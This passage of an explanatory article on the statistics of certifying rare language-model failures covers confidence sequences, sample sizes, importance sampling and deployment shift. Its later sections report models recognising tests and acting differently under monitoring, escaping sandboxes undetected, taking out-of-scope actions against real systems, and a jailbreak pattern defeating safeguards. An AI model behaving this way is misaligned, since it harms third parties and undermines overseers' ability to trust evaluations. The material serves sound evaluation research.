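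The dispute is partly about what "no problem" means. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) distinguishes three properties: independence from the stopping rule, calibration, and control of frequentist error rates. A uniform-prior bound has the first, and it is calibrated in that 95% of such bounds would be correct if real failure rates followed the prior. But it doesn't control the error rate for every model. A developer who keeps adding trials will wrongly certify models with a 1% failure rate about as often with this bound as with the Clopper-Pearson bound, because the two are almost identical.

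The Bayesian reply also fails if the evaluator leaves out failed runs. A posterior based on all ten attempts would include about 30 failures in 2,990 trials. Readers who see only the clean run must account for how it was selected. With a uniform prior and up to ten attempts, this correction raises the upper bound from 1.0% to about 1.4%, but readers can calculate it only if they know how many attempts the developer allowed.

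### Confidence sequences

The frequentist remedy for optional stopping is a **confidence sequence**, which gives an interval after each trial. With at least 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true rate. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an evaluator can therefore check the interval after every trial and stop at any point without losing the guarantee.

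An evaluator can construct such a guarantee by imagining a gambler who doubts that the failure rate is 1% or more. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against failure on each trial, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. By Ville's inequality, if the rate is at least 1%, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting lasts. The evaluator can therefore reject rates of 1% or more if the money reaches $20.

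A gambler who bet everything on a pass each time would reach $20 after 299 clean trials, but would lose it all at the first failure. A gambler who chose the stakes best suited to a true failure rate of 0.1% would need 332 clean trials, and each failure would add about 255 more. With one failure, this gambler would need 587 trials, compared with 473 for a test whose length the evaluator fixed in advance, because the betting test allows the evaluator to stop at any time.

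*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tests this approach for certifying AI agents. Across six bet sizes, the highest rate of false certification was 4.7%, within the 5% limit. The certificate is permanent once the gambler reaches the target, and in one test it remained in place through 340 consecutive failures. That is consistent with the guarantee, but so many failures would mean either that the certificate was one of the false certifications the 5% limit allows or that the system had changed. Nobody should rely on the certificate in either case.

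Running such a test against every candidate rate gives a confidence sequence. Robbins' version, which *Likelihood, Replicability and Robbins' Confidence Sequences* (2020) describes, can spread the gambler's initial money evenly over all possible failure rates. After n clean trials, the upper bound is then the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 / (n + 1)

For 300 clean trials this gives 2.9%. Other constructions give very different bounds:

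| Method | Upper bound after 300 clean trials |
|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, number of trials fixed in advance | 0.99% |
| Clopper-Pearson, 5% error split equally over three planned checks | 1.36% |
| Robbins' sequence, uniform weights | 2.9% |
| Sequence in *Chance-Constrained Inference* | 9.9% |
| Sequence in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* | 16% |

The confidence sequences in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) are poor choices for rare failures because they use Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for as much variation as if half of all trials failed. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives one-sided versions of the beta-binomial approach, which suit safety bounds better. If the evaluator needs only a few checks, planning them in advance loses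 much less precision than allowing a check after every trial.

A confidence sequence protects against errors from repeated testing only if it includes every trial. A developer who starts a new sequence after each failed run has a new 5% chance of error each time.

### Bounds for many harm categories

Testing many categories of harm creates a similar problem. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 categories with 300 separate prompts each and reports a 95% upper bound for every category. If each category's real failure rate were just above 0.99%, there would be a 64% chance that at least one category would show no failures and so get an upper bound below its real rate.

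The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of categories. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* applies it to Clopper-Pearson bounds when comparing several candidate prompts for a guardrail. With 20 categories of 300 prompts each, the bound for a category with no failures becomes 1.98%, about the same as when an evaluator checks one set of 300 trials for 20 kinds of failure. All 20 bounds are then correct together with at least 95% probability, and this guarantee covers whichever bound a reader picks out.

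The number of prompts needed in each category grows slowly with the number of categories. Anthropic's test of harmful requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. To get an upper bound below 1% for every combination at once, an evaluator would need 768 trials without a failure in each, compared with 299 for a single bound. Many evaluations are much smaller. Pal used 80 prompts in each of five harm categories and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. A category of that size with no failures has an upper bound of 3.7% on its own and 5.6% after correction.

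No correction is needed, however, if the evaluator commits in advance to making a claim only when every category is clean. If any category had a failure rate above 0.99%, that category alone would have less than a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance of a false claim would also be below 5%. A correction is needed if one category has a failure and the evaluator then reports bounds for the other 19.

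The judge's sensitivity may also differ between categories. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were worse at spotting unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance than at spotting explicit harms such as violence. If a judge catches 95% of violent responses but only 50% of dangerous financial advice, the corrected bound of 1.98% on flagged responses becomes a bound on real failures of 2.1% for violence and 4.0% for financial advice.

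## How many trials a claim about a very low rate needs

An upper bound below 1% takes 299 independent trials without a failure. The number of trials grows in proportion as the target falls, and it rises by more than half if the evaluator allows one failure:

| Target for the upper bound | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
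| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

These are counts of independent trials. If runs of the same scenario might be perfectly correlated, the evaluator needs that many scenarios.

Allowing a failure makes the test longer, but it also makes a good model much more likely to pass. For the 1% target, the chances are:

| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
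| None | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| One | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| Two | 628 | 39% | 97% |

To have a 95% chance of passing a test that allows no failures, a model needs a failure rate about 58 times lower than the target. A rate 13 times lower is enough if the evaluator allows one failure, and a rate eight times lower is enough if the evaluator allows two. The evaluator has to choose the number of allowed failures before testing.

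### Comparing two models

Showing that a new model fails less often than an old one takes far more trials than bounding the rate of either. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. With a two-sided test, which also looks for a rise, the number is 4,670. The first figure comes from a standard formula:

n per model = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

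Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real fall (the power of the test) at 80%.

With 3,679 prompts each, the old model fails about 37 times on average and the new one about 18 times. The difference between the counts has a standard deviation of about 7, so a gap of 18 is usually detectable. With 299 prompts each, the averages are 3 and 1.5, and chance variation can easily hide the difference. The number of prompts needed grows at lower rates as it does for upper bounds, so detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 37,000 prompts per model.

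Public tests are much smaller than this. Kaur simulated the fall from 1% to 0.5% on eight of them. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful instructions, had a 22.6% chance of detecting it, and the largest test, with 2,100 questions, had a 59.3% chance. If a model had no failures on AdvBench, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.57%. A test can therefore be large enough to bound a model's failure rate but far too small to show that the model has improved.

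Zero failures from a new model can easily be mistaken for evidence of improvement. Suppose the old model failed once in 300 trials and the new one had no failures in 300. If both had the same failure rate, a single failure would come from the old model half the time. With no failures from the new model, the old one would need at least five for the improvement to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

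Kaur assumes that the two models' results are independent. Running both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because differences in difficulty between prompts partly cancel. In the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts the old one also failed, roughly 1,300 prompts would be enough to detect the fall from 1% to 0.5%. There is no reduction if the two models fail on unrelated prompts.

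### Kaur's likelihood ratio

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 0.1% or half that, 0.05%. The **likelihood ratio** is the chance of the result at the first rate divided by its chance at the second. For 520 clean trials it is

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77

Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by this ratio. Someone who initially gave each rate a 50% probability would now give the higher one 44%, so 520 clean prompts barely distinguish the two rates.

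Turning the calculation round gives the number of clean trials needed to shift the odds by a chosen factor:

| Higher rate (the alternative is half of it) | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur bases the choice of factor on how bad each kind of error would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, the evidence has to shift them by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials at a rate of 1%, which is within reach of existing tests, and about 92,000 at 0.01%.

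Kaur then sets a practical ceiling of 100,000 trials. For failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even that many trials without a failure can't shift the odds by a factor of two. Kaur concludes that the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks for failures this rare and rely on other kinds of evidence.

The argument depends on using half the rate as the alternative. Kaur chose it because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. The evaluator would need about five times as many trials if the alternative were 90% of the higher rate, and about half as many if it were a model that never fails. Even with that last alternative, 520 trials without a failure would give a ratio of only 0.59 against a rate of 0.1%, so the evidence at that rate is weak whichever alternative is chosen.

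A comparison between two rates also leaves out the evidence that the same result provides about other rates. The ratio for 1% against 0.05% is 0.007, so 520 clean trials are strong evidence against a 1% failure rate. The test would look almost worthless if an evaluator published only the 0.77, and decisive if they published only the 0.007. The upper bound of 0.57% is a better single summary because it doesn't require the evaluator to pick two rates.

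Kaur's claim that a clean result can outweigh an observed failure needs care for a similar reason. When comparing rates of 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean trials favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14. But one failure in 520 trials also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model with a 1% rate would average about five failures. The clean result is therefore stronger evidence for the same conclusion and doesn't outweigh a contrary finding. With 520 trials and a lower rate half the higher one, a single failure favours the higher rate only if that rate is below about 0.27%.

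The ceiling of 100,000 trials is a judgement about budgets, and Kaur notes that skilled attackers can get round it. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds by a factor of nine, and the same shift would take about 4,400 clean prompts at a rate of 0.1%. To use this argument, an evaluator has to measure how often the campaign succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, and estimate or bound how often it succeeds against an acceptable one.

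### Forecasting the next trials

A customer may care more about whether a model will fail during its next thousand tasks than about its failure rate. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. It assumes that the tasks are independent, which excludes agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

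With a uniform prior the forecast has a short derivation. After n clean trials, the chance that the next one passes is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it does, the chance for the one after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. In the product for m further trials, nearly everything cancels:

P(next m trials are clean) = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this is almost exactly one half, whether the evaluator has run 300 trials or three million. With the Jeffreys prior the chance is approximately √( n/(n + m) ), or 71% when m equals n. After 300 clean trials, the forecasts are:

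| Further trials | Chance that all are clean, uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95% | 98% |
| 300 | 50% | 71% |
| 3,000 | 9% | 30% |
| 30,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 1.7% |

A clean test, meaning one with no failures, therefore supports a confident forecast only for far fewer trials than the test included. To be 95% sure that the next 1,000 trials will be clean, an evaluator needs about 19,000 clean trials with the uniform prior, or about 9,300 with the Jeffreys prior.

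### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Engineers who certify life-critical computer systems met this problem decades ago. Levy and Perl (2026) explain in *Bounding the Black Box* that a critical aviation function, such as flight control, must have a failure probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. To get a 95% upper bound at that level from testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

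Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) in response to requirements of this kind, as they recalled in a 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They argued that the reliability people demand of critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what engineers can demonstrate. A program may be that reliable, but no feasible amount of testing would show it.

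According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one way, because a trial can take seconds and thousands can run at once. For a study of rare harmful outputs, a team at New York University and Columbia University sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, or more than three million responses per model. An upper bound of one in a million requires about that many trials without a failure. But the responses came from only 313 requests, so even if every response had been harmless, the bound for a wider population of requests would have been about 1%.

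Scoring is another obstacle, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would leave people about 30,000 false flags to check after three million trials.

### What a one-in-a-million claim asks of the prior

A Bayesian evaluator could try to make up the shortfall with a prior. Suppose the evaluator has 300 trials without a failure and wants a 95% upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate. A Beta(1, b) prior gives a Beta(1, b + 300) posterior, whose upper bound reaches one in a million when b + 300 is about 2,995,731. The prior must therefore be equivalent to about three million passes that were never observed.

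Before any testing, this prior gives a 94.9985% probability that the failure rate is below one in a million. The 300 clean trials raise it to 95%. They supply one ten-thousandth of the passes that support the claim, and the rest are assumed in the prior. The evaluator would have reached the same conclusion without running the test.

Other priors can make the test look much more useful. If an evaluator believes that the failure rate is either one in a million or 1%, with equal probability, 300 clean trials raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 95%. The trials are fairly strong evidence against a 1% rate, but the conclusion also depends on assuming that rates in between, such as one in 10,000, are impossible. Conservative Bayesian inference guards against such hidden assumptions.

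A developer may have good grounds for a strong prior, such as a filter that blocks the harmful output by construction. A critic should then examine the evidence about the filter, because the 300 trials add almost nothing to that evidence.

### Importance sampling

When failures are rare, nearly all trials in plain sampling end without one. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million trials. **Importance sampling** reduces this number by testing failure-prone cases more often than they would naturally occur, then giving each failure a smaller weight to compensate.

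Suppose one risky kind of prompt makes up 1 in 1,000 prompts in the population. An evaluator runs 1,000 trials and uses that kind in half of them, so it is 500 times as common in the test as in the population. Each failure on a risky prompt then counts as 1/500 of a failure. If the model fails on five risky prompts and no ordinary ones, the estimated failure rate is (5/500) ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 100,000.

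The estimate is unbiased, but it isn't an upper bound. The evaluator ran only 500 ordinary prompts, and seeing no failures on those is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. Each failure on an ordinary prompt would count as about two failures, so just one would have made the estimate about 200 times as high. Importance sampling gives a low and trustworthy figure only if the evaluator has found all the important sources of failure.

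Kim and colleagues used a program that learns where failures occur. They tested three small models on school mathematics problems with varying names and numbers, and found that failures were highly concentrated. On one template, about 82% of one model's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. In the best case, their method needed 156 times fewer model runs than plain sampling for an equally precise estimate. But the program learns only from observed failures, so it doesn't improve after a round without any. The study also left out combinations of model and template with too few failures, which are the cases most like a safety evaluation that finds none.

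In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the study with 10,000 responses to each request, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model responds harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each response by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

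The method needs access to the model's weights, and any errors the judge makes carry over into its estimates. Its accuracy at rates below about one in 10,000 is also unknown, because Angell and colleagues compared it with plain sampling only on requests that produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples. For one request to the model Phi-4, they estimated a harm probability of 5 in a trillion. A harmless-looking rewording raised the estimate to 0.15%, so the first estimate is a poor guide to the risk when users word the same request differently.

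Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, checked much lower rates in a simpler setting. They used models with one to four layers and estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the most probable next one. They measured the true rates, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, using about four billion plain runs per model and type of input. They then gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling did best, but many estimates were exactly zero because the search had found no input that produced the token.

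Wu and Hilton corrected the raw estimates with a formula fitted to the known true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would know those rates in practice. An estimate of zero is also the worst possible error for a safety evaluator because, like the 0% to 0% interval from the usual formula, it implies that the failure never happens.

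### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Another approach, called splitting or subset simulation, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of responses reach a first level of severity, 10% of those reach a second, and so on for five levels, the most severe responses have a probability of one in 100,000. An evaluator can estimate each 10% from a few hundred trials if they can generate more cases like those that reached the previous level.

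Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without access to their internals. They looked for extremely long responses and, in the open models, for endless repetition, and needed as few as 200 runs for an estimate. They generated the prompts by mapping random numbers to strings of tokens, and the estimated probabilities varied substantially with the mapping. They say their results should not be read as rates in real use.

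This method suits length because length rises gradually. A model that flatly refuses a request until some wording makes it comply has no intermediate levels for the method to use. Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by using the model's internal activations, which do change gradually. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, their method was more accurate than the best existing activation-based method for two of three small models and about as accurate for the third. But it samples from a fitted approximation to the model's real activations, so any error in the fit carries over to the estimate.

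The estimate can also depend on the choice of internal signal. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses a related method, and in one of its comparisons estimates ranged from 0.5 to 1.3 in 10,000 depending on which layer guided the search and how. One setting gave an estimate of 1.3 in 10,000 with a spread of ±3.4 in 10,000. None of these methods gives a guaranteed upper bound.

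### Extrapolation

Extrapolation estimates a rate too low to observe by continuing a pattern from cases that are easier to measure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model assigns a probability to every possible response. An evaluator with access to those probabilities can calculate how likely a particular harmful sentence was, even if the model gave a harmless response instead.

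Jones and colleagues calculate this probability p for each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten riskiest queries and extend it. With 1,000 queries, they can measure the riskiest 1% and 0.1% and use those to predict the riskiest 0.001%, which would only appear among about 100,000 queries.

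The method was tested on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. The forecasts had no uncertainty estimates, and they assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones. They covered up to about a thousand times as many queries as the test.

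Wu and Hilton tried extrapolating from activations instead. Their main method splits each recorded activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them in every possible pair, so 65,000 real cases become about four billion artificial ones. It was more accurate than plain sampling but less accurate than importance sampling, though it can work without finding an input that causes the failure. Parulekar and Liu found that it tended to overestimate the rarest rates, because the parts aren't independent. Overestimating a failure rate is safer than underestimating it, but the method doesn't guarantee that the true rate is below its estimate.

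Levy and Perl describe their result as a definitive upper bound. Their proposed certification scheme uses a tool that feeds slightly altered inputs to a classifier, records its highest confidence in a wrong answer each time, and fits a normal curve to those scores. The tail of the curve then gives the probability of a failure. The bound depends on how well the curve fits the tail, and a thousand scores can fit a normal curve well in the middle without showing whether it fits at the one-in-a-million level. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a normal curve, for example when language models read text with random typing errors.

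### Guaranteed lower bounds

Nazeri and colleagues offer a firmer guarantee, but it is a lower bound rather than an upper bound. For a single fixed prompt, they treat the model's possible responses as a tree that branches at every token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities along the way. Their program searches the branches that look most likely to turn harmful. When the judge marks a partial response as harmful, the program stops following that branch and adds its probability to a running total. The true probability of a harmful response can't be lower than this total, because every branch counted in it is harmful.

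This bound doesn't depend on random sampling, so it has no 5% chance of error. A poor search makes it less useful but does not make it wrong. Calculating it requires access to the token probabilities, and it is valid only if the judge's decisions are correct. In several of the experiments the judge was a list of three chemical names or three software tools, so a response could count as harmful just for mentioning one.

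For a prompt asking a small Llama model for bomb ingredients, the search found a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million after generating 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling with the same budget produced no harmful responses and a Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 5.2%. The two limits differ by a factor of more than 100,000. More searching raises the lower bound but can't reduce the upper limit, since the unexplored branches might all be harmful. An upper bound from the tree would require finding harmless responses that together account for nearly all the probability, but long responses have far too many variations for that.

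A lower bound can still refute some claims that plain sampling can't. If a developer claimed that this model's failure rate on that prompt was below one in 10 million, the search would refute it, even though every sampled response was harmless.

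## From tested prompts to deployed use

An upper bound on the failure rate describes the population the evaluator sampled from. Developers, customers and regulators usually care about a different one, the **target population**, which is the set of prompts, users and conditions that a claim is about. For a model awaiting release, this is the prompts people will send it, under the settings they will use.

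### When a bound carries over

A bound on the failure rate applies to deployed use if the evaluator draws the test prompts at random from the target population, or reweights the results to match it. The model's settings must also match those used in deployment. Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of harmful requests without claude.ai's standing instructions and on 0.47% with them, so a failure rate measured in one setup is wrong for the other.

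If the test prompts come from a different population than the deployed prompts, a test with no failures puts no limit on the deployed failure rate. Kaur shows this with a counterexample in which all the failures occur on prompts that tests almost never sample but users send constantly. Suppose a model fails on every prompt of one kind and on nothing else. If that kind makes up 1 in 1,000 test prompts, a 300-prompt test will miss it 74% of the time, and the evaluator will then report an upper bound of 0.99%. If the same kind makes up 90% of what users send, the deployed failure rate is 90%.

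Kaur also compared two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On a similarity score based on word frequencies, benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. Similarity scores based on a neural network's representations of the text averaged 0.19 and 0.055. On two other measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them is not evidence that either resembles deployed use.

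These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because any set of prompts about one subject will be more alike than a set of general conversations, and text similarity doesn't measure how often a model fails. Most ordinary queries are harmless, so a model may well help with harmful requests less often in ordinary use than on a benchmark. Kaur notes that the comparison covers only ordinary traffic. The benchmarks could still be close to what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question.

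### Reweighting to the mix of real use

Suppose the 300 prompts in the running example consist of 285 single-message requests and 15 requests that come late in a long conversation. In deployed use, the two types are equally common. The deployed failure rate is then

½ × (rate for single messages) + ½ × (rate for long conversations)

If the test's only failure is on a single message, the estimate is ½ × 1/285, or 0.18%. If it is in a long conversation, the estimate is ½ × 1/15, or 3.3%. The unweighted rate is 0.33% in both cases.

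After a clean result, the evaluator looks for the highest deployed rate that still gives the test a 5% chance of finding nothing. That worst case puts all the failures in long conversations, which the test barely sampled. Fifteen clean trials allow a failure rate of up to 18.1% there, and half of that is 9.1%. The bound depends on how common long conversations are in use:

| Share of long conversations in use | 95% upper bound on the deployed rate |
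|---|---|
| 5%, as in the test | 0.99% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 14.5% |

An evaluator who expected equal shares could have tested 150 prompts of each type, and a clean result would then have supported 0.99%.

Survey statisticians often summarise the precision lost to weighting as a smaller effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here the effective sample size is 57, and putting 57 trials without a failure into the usual formula gives a bound of 5.1%. That bound is too low. If the model failed in 15% of long conversations and never on single messages, the deployed rate would be 7.5%, yet the test would still find no failures 8.7% of the time.

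Reweighting corrects only for differences that the evaluator has identified and measured. Within each type, the tested prompts still have to resemble the deployed ones. If the test omits a type, the results are consistent with the model failing on every prompt of that type, so the bound can't be lower than that type's share of use. The shares usually come from logs of an earlier model, and people may use a new model differently, especially if it can do more.

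### From a rate to a number of failures

Even an upper bound of 0.1% allows up to 1,000 failures over a million uses. The bound from the 300 clean trials in the running example allows up to about 9,900.

The 1,000 is an average. If the failure rate were exactly 0.1% and uses were independent, the actual count would exceed about 1,050 only 5% of the time. Deployed failures can also come in bursts, for instance when many people copy the same prompt. Bursts don't change the average, but they make very high counts more likely.

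Multiplying the bound by the number of uses works only if each use is one trial. Suppose an evaluator tests single actions by an agent and finds an upper bound of 0.1% per action, while users give the agent tasks that take 50 actions each. A million tasks could then include up to 50,000 failed actions. If the actions are independent, up to 4.9% of tasks contain at least one failed action.

### Attackers choose their prompts

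A bound on the average failure rate assumes that prompts arrive as if drawn at random. An attacker looks for prompts on which the model fails, so the risk from an attacker depends on whether such prompts exist and how hard they are to find.

An attacker who can easily make many attempts can find a rare failure even by guessing blindly. If the failure rate is 0.1%, an attacker who sends 1,000 independent random prompts has a 63% chance of at least one success, and one who sends 3,000 has a 95% chance. A skilled attacker learns from each refusal and needs fewer prompts. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse or publish it, and the failure itself then changes the target population, since a kind of prompt that was absent from ordinary use can become common within days.

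OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how expert testers at AISI found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited cybersecurity content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. The testers then built software that kept the pattern in place over many turns and applied it to each request. Evaluators could not have predicted this result well from the number of failures on the same requests without the pattern.

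*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of Claude Code's auto mode. In the commissioned test, no attacks succeeded across 72 scenarios with ten runs each. Johann Rehberger later reported success rates of roughly 60 to 80% on a small sample. Both results can be correct because the tests sampled different populations of attacks.

For a claim about attackers, each trial should be a whole attack campaign. If ten independent campaigns with the same skill and budget all fail, the upper bound on the chance that another such campaign succeeds is 26%. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 campaigns, all of them failures. OpenAI advises that "safeguard testing should match the adversary", and warns that a test with too weak an attacker supports only a narrower claim, while one with too large a budget can overstate the problem.

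### Models that recognise tests

Sampling prompts at random from real use makes the tested prompts representative, but it doesn't help if the model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Let r be the share of test trials in which the model suspects a test. The failure rate that the evaluator measures is

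r × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

In the worst case, the model never fails when it suspects a test, so only the other trials provide evidence about deployed use. If the model suspects a test in 96% of trials (r = 96%), only about 12 of 300 trials provide that evidence. The upper bound on the failure rate when the model doesn't suspect a test is then 0.99% ÷ 0.04, or about 25%. More trials of the same kind would lower this bound slowly, because the model would suspect a test in about 24 of every 25.

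That worst case goes well beyond what AISI measured. A model can raise the possibility of a test and then act as it would have anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to measure something closer to an effect. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored how strongly each transcript showed the model treating the situation as a test. Transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 if the internal evidence connected that awareness to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring that high was 43% for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

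Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2's more frequent suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) had already listed as a limitation the possibility that test awareness was more common than the company believed. Cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, and in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, evaluators can't use the 43% to correct a failure rate.

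Outside evidence is mixed on whether models change their behaviour when they are tested or monitored. Apollo, an independent evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by telling it that high scores might lead developers to block its release or remove its abilities. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly, even though 52% of its reasoning traces showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the control condition. But AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's paper.

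A model that thinks it is in a test can also behave worse than it would in real use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security exercises. The developers of the exercises had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which was false because of a configuration error. A model might attack a company it thinks is simulated but not one it thinks is real. So the measured rate can be too high or too low, and an interval can't show which.

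To see whether cues that reveal a test change a model's behavior, an evaluator can run the same scenarios with and without them and compare the failure rates. An evaluator can also score a random sample of real conversations after release. These come from the target population, at least for past use, but any failures in them have already reached users.

### Counts in published reports

To calculate a bound, a reader needs the number of failures and the number of trials. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact values for both. None of the nine disclosures described how strongly the trials were correlated.

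The 2023 Claude 2 model card, which reports four cases in 328 prompts, is among the nine. Kaur calculates an exact two-sided 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce a harmful response. The card doesn't give the rate per response. If a prompt counted as a case when at least one of its five responses was harmful, that rate was between 0.24% and 1.2%, a fivefold range.

Some 2026 documents give exact counts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports 2 failures in 500 samples, which gives an upper bound of 1.25% on the failure rate if the samples are independent. A bound for security challenges outside the test would depend on how many different challenges the test included.

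Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope, which affected real people and organisations. The two-sided 95% interval is 10% to 36%. AISI had given the model a security challenge with internet access on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. The interval describes repeated runs under those conditions, so it does not apply to the released models that have the safeguards.

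A failure rate can depend heavily on which runs are included in the denominator. 凤凰网科技 reports that when AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alert. That figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its runs overall. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there. The 45% is more useful for judging what the model can do when it tries, and the 16% for estimating how often it escapes undetected.

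The denominators differ far more in Anthropic's search for security incidents. The company first found three incidents among roughly 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, a rate of about 2 in 100,000. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, which put the rate below 1 in 100 million. The rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 because the wider search included many transcripts in which such an incident could hardly have happened, not because the models became safer. All four incidents also came from exercises built by the same partner, so they are closer to one cluster than to four independent events.

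### Comparing 3.1% with 3.3%

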